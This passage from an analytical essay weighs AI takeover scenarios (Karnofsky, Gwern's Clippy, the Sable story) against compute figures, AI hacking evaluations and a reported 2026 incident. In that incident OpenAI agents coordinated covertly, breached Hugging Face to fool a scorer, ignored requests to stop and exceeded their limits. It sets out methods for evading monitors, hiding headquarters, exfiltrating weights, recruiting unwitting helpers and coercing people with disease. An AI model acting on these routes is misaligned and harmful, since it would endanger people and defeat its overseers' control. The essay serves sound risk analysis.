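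The copies would also have to compete with customers for chips. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the discussion of *Counting AGIs*, one commenter argued that a company with human-level AI would outbid every other customer, since it could turn rented chips into skilled labour and sell it. Another answered that long contracts already cover many of the chips, and that customers would take time to decide to buy the new labour. They disagree mostly about how fast the number of copies would grow in the first few months.

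### A headquarters that nobody can switch off

Karnofsky describes two ways the copies might escape human control. In the first, people deploy AI everywhere because it is profitable. AIs help run companies, and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. They behave well, apart from a few incidents that don't stop people from using them. Meanwhile, they wait for a moment when they could all act together, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

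But most of the copies run in a limited number of places. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If the plan became obvious too early, people could shut down or attack the main sites. The AIs therefore need a headquarters with room for servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to people. The AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake the records to hide that they were doing their own work instead of the company's. Or they might defend a piece of territory with drones they already controlled.

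Once a headquarters exists, the AIs there can expand it by earning money and buying more chips. People might see that these AIs wanted independence without realising what they planned. Later the headquarters might be too well armed to attack, as Karnofsky says many small countries already are.

In the second case, people are cautious and give human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's chips. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, finds a few human helpers and starts earning money to rent more chips. From outside, this might look like an investment firm renting computers to run its trading strategies. Caution about deployment therefore leaves more chips for an escaped AI to use, although few would be idle if demand were as high as it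 was in 2026.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how many copies a base could run. Its 2025 estimate implies about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, and OpenAI's computing used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of that year. A base with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of about 150,000 people on 11 megawatts, roughly what 9,000 American homes use, and a front company could plausibly rent that much computing. A base for 100 million workers would be impossible to hide underground, because it would need nearly half the world's AI chips and 7.5 gigawatts, about four times OpenAI's entire power supply at the end of 2025.

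More efficient models would let a small base hold more copies each year. On these figures, though, a population large enough to rival humanity would have to stay mostly in data centres that people control. Karnofsky answers that those copies could side with the headquarters when it attacked. People could switch off the copies they caught, but they would lose the use of their own servers and robots. That would be a very large loss, but people who knew they were about to lose everything might well accept it.

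### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky says little about how AIs would coordinate. In a footnote he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. One critic replied that AIs in contact with each other would not necessarily trust each other. A person could pretend to be an AI and email the others to ask about the plan, and the companies running the AIs could read the messages. The critic's larger point was that most ways for AIs to check one another's intentions, such as inspecting each other's code, would also help people check them. If people had deployed millions of hostile AIs without noticing, the AIs might find it hard to check intentions too.

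Copies of a single model have some advantage here because they have had the same training, so each should be good at predicting the others. But copies with the same goal could still be rivals, as two identical people would be if each wanted to be president. This would be a problem if each copy cared mainly about its own survival or its own task. AIs can evidently join forces without permission, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but a worldwide conspiracy would have to hold together for much longer.

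Large numbers do not make AIs hostile. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that billions of human-level AIs running at 100 times human speed would amount to a superintelligence, since together they would soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war. It says, however, that if each copy were as decent as the writer's friends, the group would probably not kill everyone. The group could switch off every copy after a fixed time and have newer copies watch the older ones. One commenter objected that a civilisation of AIs can go wrong in ways a single AI doesn't, for example by building a more dangerous successor. The writer accepted that the plan would be deeply irresponsible, and claimed only that it was not almost certain to fail.

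The most common objection to Karnofsky's argument is that AIs would keep one another in check, because many companies and governments will have them and any AIs that attacked would face others of similar strength. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to many stories about new weapons. But he says that if the AIs have more in common with each other than with people and are willing to cooperate, only the total strength of AIs against humans matters.

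That answer works only if the AIs take the same side. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used more chips than any other AI developer Epoch AI examined, but only 28% of the total used by the five developers and about 12% of the world's stock. If each developer's AIs wanted something different, no group could count on overpowering the rest. They might form a coalition, as people with conflicting aims often do when they expect to share the gains. But they would have to agree on how to divide the world, and the others would need some assurance that the strongest group would keep to the agreement once humans were defeated.

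Competition from other AIs might also force an AI to act early. One commenter pointed out that an AI cannot simply wait in hiding for ten years, because people who have built one such system will build others, and any of those might strike first. Acting early makes an AI more likely to fail publicly.

### Where more workers don't help

Karnofsky expects the copies to make money and develop technology quickly. An analysis posted on an online forum later in 2022 questioned this. Its writer asked how a manager would find jobs for a million new employees who all arrived at once, without their work interfering with one another's. AIs could do much of the managing themselves. But physical products also need prototypes, factories, trials and regulators' approval, and hundreds of millions of people could not do all of that from their computers.

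In AI research, chips would be scarce. Epoch AI guesses that the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people in total, so even a small part of its 7 million digital workers would be a huge addition if they were good enough to do research. But those workers would run on the same kind of chips as their experiments, so if OpenAI used all its chips to run AI researchers, it would have none left to test their ideas.

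Laboratory work would delay the copies, as it would Yudkowsky's AI. Extra copies could work on many weapons at once, which would improve the chance that one weapon worked, but they could not make any single experiment finish sooner.

### Enough workers, but no weapon yet

If human-level AI arrives and is cheap to run, its labour could rival that of a large country within a few years. The 2025 and 2026 figures support this, but they are very uncertain. Such a workforce could earn a lot of money, search more software for weaknesses than human defenders could check, and pursue thousands of research projects at once. However, the AI copies would begin as remote workers running in buildings someone else owns, without a country's land, factories or soldiers.

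To explain how the AIs would then win, Karnofsky borrows methods from other takeover stories. His AIs might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, break into computers worldwide until they can disable most of what others own, or use extremely powerful weapons such as engineered diseases. He calls the details speculative and says that nobody should rely on any one way of stopping the AIs. Hundreds of millions of skilled workers would probably find a good method if one exists, but their numbers do not show that one exists or that they could carry it out before people noticed.

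The AIs would also have to keep the power on after they won. Commenters on the post disagreed about how hard this would be. One thought that even a minimal post-apocalyptic economy would take thousands of robots able to do human jobs, and that a million would probably be enough. Another thought the AIs could use existing chips and scrap for 30 years before they had to make their own chips. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on who is right, since the AIs could enslave people to do the work.

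The 2022 forum analysis found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but did not consider hundreds of millions of copies necessary for it. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so the analysis predicted that governments would pay for the first human-level AI and treat it as a military secret. Governments might put it in a fortified site with its own power supply, guarded by people who distrusted the outside world. The AIs would then have a headquarters without having to trick anyone into providing one.

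But a small group of AIs would need more than a safe place to run. If there were only 10,000 human-level copies, about as many as the leading AI companies have employees, and they could not make more, they would have little advantage over a human organisation of the same size, apart from working around the clock and perhaps thinking faster. They could not win a conventional war or outproduce the human economy. They could defeat humanity only with something that lets a few overcome many, such as an engineered disease or control of existing weapons, and with that they might not need the other 300 million copies.

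## Taking over computer networks: Gwern's Clippy story

An AI that can break into other people's computers can use those instead of buying chips or building machines. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story about an AI that does this. Branwen, who writes about machine learning, wanted to imagine an AI becoming superhuman within days using only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. The story is therefore mostly about speed, and goes from a routine experiment to the end of human control in about a week.

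### From an overnight experiment to a billion machines

A researcher at a fictional company called MoogleBook starts a training run to satisfy a reviewer and goes out drinking. The run is just small enough to avoid the reporting rules for large runs. During the night the model, HQU, works out that it is a program in training, that another program sets its reward, and that it might be able to alter that program. It has also read an old text about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers to make paperclips. HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at about 0.001%. But Clippy could take over the world and set its own reward as high as it liked, so even that tiny chance starts to affect HQU's choices. HQU then takes each Clippy-like choice as more evidence that it is Clippy.

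MoogleBook trains its models on live websites, so HQU can reach the internet. It breaks into a badly written site and copies all 50 terabytes of itself to a machine outside the company. No alarm goes off in the story, although finishing the copy in five hours would require sending 22 gigabits a second without a pause, which a company guarding against theft of its models ought to notice.

Clippy hurries because it has only one copy and can't be sure its escape went unnoticed. If it were sure, it would do better to spread quietly for years. It makes several hundred million dollars by exploiting a flaw in a new cryptocurrency and spends the money on renting chips. When a sales representative wants to see the customer, Clippy makes a video call with a synthetic face. It uses the chips to find a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers and many household devices, and installs itself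 on about a billion machines.

Branwen estimates how much computing this provides. HQU trained for one day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. Clippy can spare half its machines for research, so over a week it has

(500 million machines × 7 days) ÷ (4,096 × 8 machines × 1 day) ≈ 107,000

times as much computing as HQU used, or about 1,000 times as much as the largest training run in history.

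When security researchers start to study the intruder, Clippy keeps them busy with online quarrels and gets some of them fired by forging offensive posts in their names. By the time the better-organised parts of the internet shut themselves down, Clippy has trained a successor, Clippy2, which matches the best human minds at almost everything and soon has a thousand copies.

One reader asked why slightly simpler models had not already taken over, given that a researcher in the story can run something like HQU overnight. The story's only explanation is that HQU was lucky.

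### The step from computers to matter

On the second Friday, after the shutdown has caused a worldwide recession, Clippy2 turns people into "gray goo" with nanomachines that spread, feed and copy themselves. Hacking does not kill anyone directly in the story. Branwen then lists things people are supposed to do but often don't, such as protecting nuclear arsenals from cyberattack and not acting on false alarms. A month later the "remaining" long-range missiles launch, which suggests that others had launched earlier. Branwen doesn't describe a war or say who died of what.

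Clippy has already acted on the physical world once, on the Monday, when it hijacked drones to help knock out a government AI that had detected it. That required only existing drones and one target, whereas the nanomachines require a factory, or at least a laboratory, and Branwen doesn't explain who makes the first ones. In Yudkowsky's version, this step involved a person with a beaker and a week of deliveries. Clippy2 would have to do it during a recession, with much of the internet down, and the same doubts apply about how many experiments it would need.

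The hacking itself is much easier to check against real events.

### How well AI can break in

In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI. The institute has since built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to cross, and it estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

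The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, this simulation represents an industrial control system, which makes it the closest of these tests to physical machinery.

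These results show that a model can carry out a long attack without help. But AISI told the model to attack and gave it a way into the network. The network had no defenders, and the model lost nothing by setting off alerts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A 60% success rate is also low for an AI that has to take over many networks, since the chance of taking ten in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. But an intruder that nobody notices can try again, so the AI's chances depend a lot on whether anyone is monitoring the networks.

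Network intrusions often go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models used basic methods to get in, and in the most serious case they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

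Clippy's first night therefore looks less far-fetched than it did in 2022. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own, and none of them tried to copy itself elsewhere. They mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped when it recognised this.

Criminals supply the hostile aims that were missing in those tests. In SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, Google's security researchers describe a system that looked for flaws in French media and education websites and exploited them without human approval. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that one person used AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The confirmed result was stolen data, including medical records. In both cases a person chose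 the targets, and in the second the agents did not communicate with one another.

### Seven hundred agents and one target

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was much closer to Clippy in its scale and coordination. OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and meant to keep every agent separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigation also found that some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest.

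These agents cooperated for several days, though they also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. Karnofsky's critics doubted that AIs could trust each other enough to cooperate.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one and took a limited amount of private data. They then went back to OpenAI's own network and got administrator access to a research cluster. They were also hard to remove. OpenAI's security team had rebuilt the system where an earlier group of agents left messages, without realising how important the messages were, and by 8 July agents were running a new message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm eleven days later.

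However, the agents never gained lasting control. They were running on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop them, and it began to once it understood what was happening. Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion, largely with its own AI, and found no tampering with its public models, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026).

Their aims were also much narrower than Clippy's. Most joined the attack to find out how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because Clippy isn't malicious either. It seeks a higher reward and takes over the world to protect it. The agents pursued their own reward by breaking into another company, and some recognised that this was out of bounds. But Wijk and colleagues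 describe no motives beyond passing the test and helping other agents pass. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into websites belonging to the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *More rogue AI attacks reported* (Gibson, 2026). Websites are usually well separated from the systems that run power stations or fire weapons.

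### What control of a network is worth

The theft is the most believable part of Branwen's story. In February 2025, hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, more than Clippy steals in total. An AI with that much money could rent computers and hire people if it could spend the money before anyone traced it.

A few copies of Clippy on rented or stolen machines could go unnoticed for a long time, but a billion machines running at full power could not. If each used 200 watts, together they would draw 200 gigawatts, around 6% of the world's electricity. Grid operators would see the jump within hours, and owners would notice their computers running hot. Clippy could run the machines at lower power, but then it would lose much of the computing it needs to create Clippy2 in a week.

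Cyberattacks can do enormous damage, but people have usually been able to work around the disruption. In 2017 malware wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk. Staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand, according to its chairman, and rebuilt 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. One essential record survived by luck, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. In 2022 an attack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines, but the turbines kept running.

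An AI could attack everything at once and keep attacking while people made repairs, which no human group has done. Power cuts lasting months would stop water pumps and food deliveries, which could kill very many people. But they would also shut down most of the AI's computers. The AI would have to keep electricity flowing to its own machines, and power station operators could then work out which sites it was protecting.

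Weapons would give the AI more direct power. Clippy takes over drones through their wireless connections, and an AI in control of a large military fleet could kill many people quickly. But after the first attack, someone has to recharge, reload and repair the drones. As far as is publicly known, nuclear-armed states keep their launch systems off the public internet and require people to carry out a launch. An AI might find it easier to deceive those people with a false warning than to fire the missiles itself, and Branwen's list of false alarms points more toward deception. But a nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories that the AI still needed.

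Isolating a system from the internet protects it only partly. Clippy gets into a secret supercomputer partly through its air-conditioning repairman, and any isolated system occasionally needs visitors and software updates. But each of these routes takes planning and often requires fooling someone, so an AI would struggle to use thousands of them in one afternoon. Older machinery with hand-operated valves and switches is safer still, as long as enough people remember how to use it.

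### Would defenders find the flaws first?

Clippy wins because it finds a flaw in Linux that nobody else has found. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that this advantage should disappear over time. He accepts that an AI would find plenty of flaws if the attacker were the only one who had it. But if software companies have similar tools, they can find and remove flaws in their own code before releasing it, which would leave little for a later attacker to use.

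He expects some flaws to remain, because people are bad at specifying what they want a program to do and because nobody will bother to perfect unimportant software. He doesn't think either reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He says that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for those systems, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence would be.

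His evidence for the trend is thin. It comes from a survey of bug rates that he had an AI compile, and he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. But his logic is good, and it shows a weakness in Branwen's plot. In Clippy's world the government already owns a model about a hundred times the size of HQU, and someone could have used it to look for bugs in Linux years earlier.

The usual reply is that defenders have to install the improvements in time, including in hospitals, factories and cheap cameras whose makers went out of business, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. Attackers seem to be moving faster at present. SlashGear reports that they exploited more than 20 zero-days, flaws that a program's makers have had no chance to fix, in August 2026, up from an average of about eight a month a year earlier. Buterin's argument concerns the long run, so this does not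 refute it, and he concedes that his defences may be unrealistic on a short timeline. A takeover in the next few years would come during the period when he expects attackers to do best.

Defenders also need AIs they can trust, and the Hugging Face investigation shows why this could be difficult. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they said they could not rule out that it had. An AI that reviews a country's software could leave flaws in place for its own use, and people might have to rely on another AI to find them.

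The government in Branwen's story has a defense against this, but it works too slowly. Its AI, LevAIthan, consists of many weaker models that can communicate only in human-readable language, which overseers audit. LevAIthan detects Clippy on Monday and tells the overseers to shut everything down. They lack the authority to do that, so they rerun the analysis to make sure, and Clippy's drones arrive during the second run. A faster system might have saved them, but it would have been harder to audit, so they would have had less reason to believe its warning.

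### Can hacking win by itself?

The story needs hacking because, without it, Clippy would have stayed on MoogleBook's chips until the run ended the next day. It is harder to say whether hacking would be enough for a takeover if Clippy2 could not make nanomachines.

Clippy2 would still have a billion computers, a great deal of money and some drones. It could threaten to cut off a country's power unless the government did what it wanted, and this might work for a while. But the blackmail would give people a strong reason to replace the equipment Clippy2 relied on. They could disconnect power stations from the network, run them by hand and wipe infected machines, though this would be hugely expensive. Clippy2 could slow them down, but it would have no obvious way to stop them for good. To make its position permanent, it would need people who obeyed it or machines that could do their work.

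After the July attack, one forum writer suggested a quieter route that does not involve a billion machines. Agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to find it. The company would keep supplying chips and training better models, which would join the operation and make it harder to detect. As the company handed over more of its work and governments came to depend on its models, the agents might become able to seize power. In this version, the agents use hacking mostly to avoid discovery, and they gain physical power from what people voluntarily hand over.

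Both versions require the AI to stay hidden until it has something more than network access. Clippy gives up most of its secrecy in the first week because it fears someone has already noticed it. If its nanomachines then took a year instead of a day, people would know throughout that year what they were fighting, and they would still control the power supply.

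## Disease and hired workers: the Sable story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable in three chapters, "Realization", "Expansion" and "Ascension". Sable avoids Clippy's mistake of revealing itself while people still run the power stations by keeping people at work for years. It finds helpers who don't know whom they are working for, then releases a disease that leaves everyone in need of its medical advice. It gets rid of humanity only once machines can do the remaining work.

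### Sixteen hours of mathematics

In "Realization", a company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable and tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Sable has a long-term memory, thinks better the more chips it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. It produces 100 of these strings a second on each chip for 16 hours, more than a trillion in total. If each string were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

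Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and monitors its reasoning for signs of trouble. But according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's way of thinking changes so much within an hour that the monitors stop recognising the signs. Sable decides it could achieve more without its restrictions. It has no direct internet access, but it knows that in the morning Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking solved the problems. It therefore repeats certain thoughts while it works, and the training builds them into every later copy. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks start carrying out the plan.

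80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, retold the story in a 40-minute video and changed much of this chapter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the video's makers, explains that they wanted a simpler plot and an AI closer to existing ones. They wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, though they don't think the book's version is unrealistic. Their Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. These changes create some new difficulties for the AI, because people can read reasoning in words, separate copies have to coordinate, and a company can stop a model from altering itself.

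The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, disliked the book's original set-up. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, he called the extra intelligence that Sable gets from extra chips a deus ex machina, which he argued turns a story about many AIs improving over years into one about a single AI that becomes dangerous overnight. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly complained that the book barely defends its assumption of a very rapid jump in ability. A commenter in *More was possible*, an online discussion of her review, pointed out that Sable considers making itself much smarter but decides to wait because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would share its goals.

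The commenter is right that Sable does most of its plotting before any intelligence explosion. But Galvanic still never sees an earlier, clumsier model try something similar and fail, which would have served as a warning.

### Escape and money

In "Expansion", the copies steal Sable's eight-terabyte file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. The book suggests several ways they might do it, including hiring corporate spies and hiding the data in ordinary file transfers. Sending eight terabytes in a month would take about 25 megabits a second, roughly the same as one high-quality video stream, so this theft would be much easier to miss than Clippy's. Sable then gets 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and borrowed computing power. That is only 1% of the chips it had on its first night, but nobody is monitoring them.

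The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AISI describes tests of some skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, AISI tested each skill separately in a sealed environment, with simulated payment and cloud companies where possible. It does not claim that a model with every skill could combine them to do the whole job. Real cloud companies can also ask for identification or cancel an account when a payment turns out to be stolen. The latest results are from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't cover the stronger models of 2026.

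Sable also breaks back into Galvanic and replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model meant for the public, with one of its own design. Once Galvanic releases the replacement, Sable is in contact with ordinary people all over the world.

### People who don't know whom they work for

Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams and take remote freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to get through interviews. A human intermediary sets up advanced robots for Sable in a remote barn. Sable also bribes researchers and funds questionable foreign laboratories.

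People have already earned money from remote jobs under false identities. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had kept company laptops running in her home so that North Koreans could pose as American remote workers. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme involved more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. An AI able to do the work could presumably earn money the same way, though it would still need someone to receive the laptops.

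There is less evidence of AIs recruiting people. In a 2023 safety test that OpenAI described, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. But researchers had set up the test and were helping GPT-4. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two other examples. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people, and hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that an AI had made up. These cases show that people will act on an AI's words, but nobody in them worked for months on a secret project.

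People can also take part in something terrible without knowing it. In 2017 two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a television show. The deception had to last only a few minutes, and police arrested both women within days.

Sable has to keep its helpers fooled for much longer. This is easiest when the job is ordinary, since a warehouse worker rarely asks what a motor is for. In a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, colleagues and safety officers do ask what the work is for. For its most dangerous job, Sable therefore relies on a researcher in San Francisco who thinks he is making a virus that will cure several diseases.

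### Why the disease spares most people

By then Sable worries mainly about other AIs. It has sabotaged rival companies by spoiling their training runs and causing scandals, but some military laboratories are on isolated networks it can't reach. It wants to weaken human control, but if a virus killed everyone, no one would be left to run the power stations Sable depends on. So Yudkowsky and Soares have Sable use a virus that lets it choose whom to save.

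The disease spreads as a mild cold, and about a month later its victims develop 12 kinds of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of these and are in short supply. Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after analyzing a patient's genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity has died, including many AI researchers who had attended a conference in San Francisco. Nobody opposes automation anymore because there are too few workers. The cancers then return, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

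A disease that makes people dependent on the AI can work even if it misses many people, whereas one meant to kill everyone has to reach everyone, and the AI has to be able to manage without people before releasing it. The survivors keep the electricity on and have good reason to give the AI more chips, laboratories and factories. Anyone who wants to switch it off has to explain what will happen to the patients. The drawback for the AI is that billions of people stay alive for years and might find out what it did.

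Sable's power over them also depends on how scarce the treatment is. If each patient needed one hour on one chip, the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents could serve all 8.3 billion people in about 23 days. A shortage of computing alone would therefore not give Sable this power for long, though it could still favour some patients if the cures were slow to make or the cancers kept returning. The virus would also be hard to design, since known cancer-causing viruses usually take years or decades to cause cancer.

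In "Ascension", three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes superintelligent and invents molecular machines in about a week. People then die either because it kills them or because its reactors boil the oceans. This is as sudden as anything in Yudkowsky's earlier story, but Sable already has robots and the world already depends on it, so people would live longer if nanotechnology took more time but would still have little chance of winning.

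### The people behind one chip

Sable would lose a lot by killing everyone early, including the many workers needed to make and install an AI chip. Manufacturers melt silicon in containers made with very pure quartz, much of it from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. They grow the silicon into large crystals and slice them into wafers. At a factory in Taiwan, technicians etch circuits into the wafers with machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Other factories add memory and test the finished chip, and a crew installs it in a data centre.

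The chip then needs electricity every second it runs. If the electricity comes from a gas-fired power station, people have to maintain the wells, pipeline, turbines and power lines.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed watching for the point at which AIs could survive and multiply without people, and thought it might plausibly come within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know has never been written down. For example, someone in Taiwan knows which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

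Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on many of these jobs because automating them is profitable. She also expects future AIs to be good at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. If she is right, workers could help AIs acquire the knowledge well before any takeover.

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of dependence and track how the number falls, because it could become dangerously low long before it reaches zero. Once an AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to bribe or threaten enough of them. They wouldn't all need to be experts, since the AI could watch through head-mounted cameras and tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee accepts that this could work but thinks it would still take tens of millions of people. He says machines may do 99% of a job, but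 the last 1% still needs someone on site, and the sites are all over the world, including places like a mine in Chile.

### Robots instead of nanotechnology

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argues that an AI has to replace this labour if it wants to kill everyone and survive. He thinks nanotechnology would be the best way to do so, for the same reasons it suits Yudkowsky's AI, but that an AI could manage without it. The AI would first take over one country through human puppets, then build a robot industry there, and finally attack everyone else with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones.

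Turchin guesses that the second step would take about a year and that chip factories would be the hardest part. He says the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which could be difficult to hide. Sable's plan avoids this problem because the disease gives people a reason to build the robot factories openly.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a similar order even without a takeover: AIs first direct human workers, then run fully automated robot factories, and later use nanotechnology. Sable goes through all three stages. The difficult part is getting from the first to the second in the story's two or three years.

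Robots in 2026 are a long way from this. According to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, robot arms with dexterous hands can use scissors and prepare loose-leaf tea, and companies that focus on humanoid robots have raised about $10.8 billion. Cotra estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids are being made, and she and Lee agree that they aren't very useful yet. She mostly blames their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their hands are also inadequate and that they are too expensive to run and repair. Robots that break down often are also of little help if people have to repair them.

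Suppose factories made 10,000 humanoids in the first year, doubled their output every year, and never lost a robot. After n years the total would be

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This gives 70,000 robots after three years and about 20 million after eleven. To reach 20 million in three years, output would have to grow about 44-fold each year. A world fighting a plague might expand production much faster than normal, and one robot working day and night could replace several people. Specialised machines would also do some of the work. But if the robots were anything like those of 2026, Sable would still need a very large human workforce after three years.

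### Would people suspect an AI?

The obstacles to Sable's plan also look easier to strengthen than the story suggests. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Galvanic does no real safety testing, even though Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an autonomous AI caused the plague. He finds this unrealistic now and even less likely in a world with AIs that capable. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or using simple AIs to check what stronger ones write, would give people more chances to catch Sable.

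The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers about a week later, but those agents were not trying to stay hidden for years. The story also gives investigators a reason to look at AI, because the arrested researcher says that his AI suggested the virus. They check the logs and find that the AI had repeatedly warned him against the plan, and Sable is safe only if they look no further.

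Alexander, by contrast, thinks the hacking, the AI boyfriends and the bioweapon are unnecessary, because people would hand the economy over to AI anyway for ordinary commercial reasons. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005 who thought nobody would be so careless.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts only the ending of the Sable story and doesn't ask readers to believe the details. Its *Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that even a few plausible choices soon make any particular path unlikely. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, also from the book's resources, calls the scenario "especially slow and comprehensible" and says the story could have skipped the middle chapter by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself. *Why did you pick this setup?* offers other beginnings, including one in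 which AI improves gradually, with no breakthrough, until the AIs together are able to push people aside.

This is a fair answer to critics who object to a single trick, such as the way Sable steals its weights, but it is less convincing for problems that several versions of the story share. Whether Sable steals money or earns it, and whether it bribes a scientist or befriends one, it still has to spend years depending on people who could discover it. An AI that jumped straight to superintelligence could skip those years only with something like nanotechnology.

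### What Sable could do without

Sable could manage without most of its early methods. If it failed to steal its weights, it could act through the copies Galvanic sells. It could use company staff or automated laboratories instead of freelancers, although it would still need people for physical work until it had enough robots.

The disease is harder to replace because Sable is in a hurry. Without the disease, people might still automate the economy for profit, as Alexander expects, and Sable could wait for that. But the military laboratories Sable cannot reach would keep working in the meantime, and one of them might build an AI that could expose or defeat it. Sable therefore needs the disease only if waiting is too risky.

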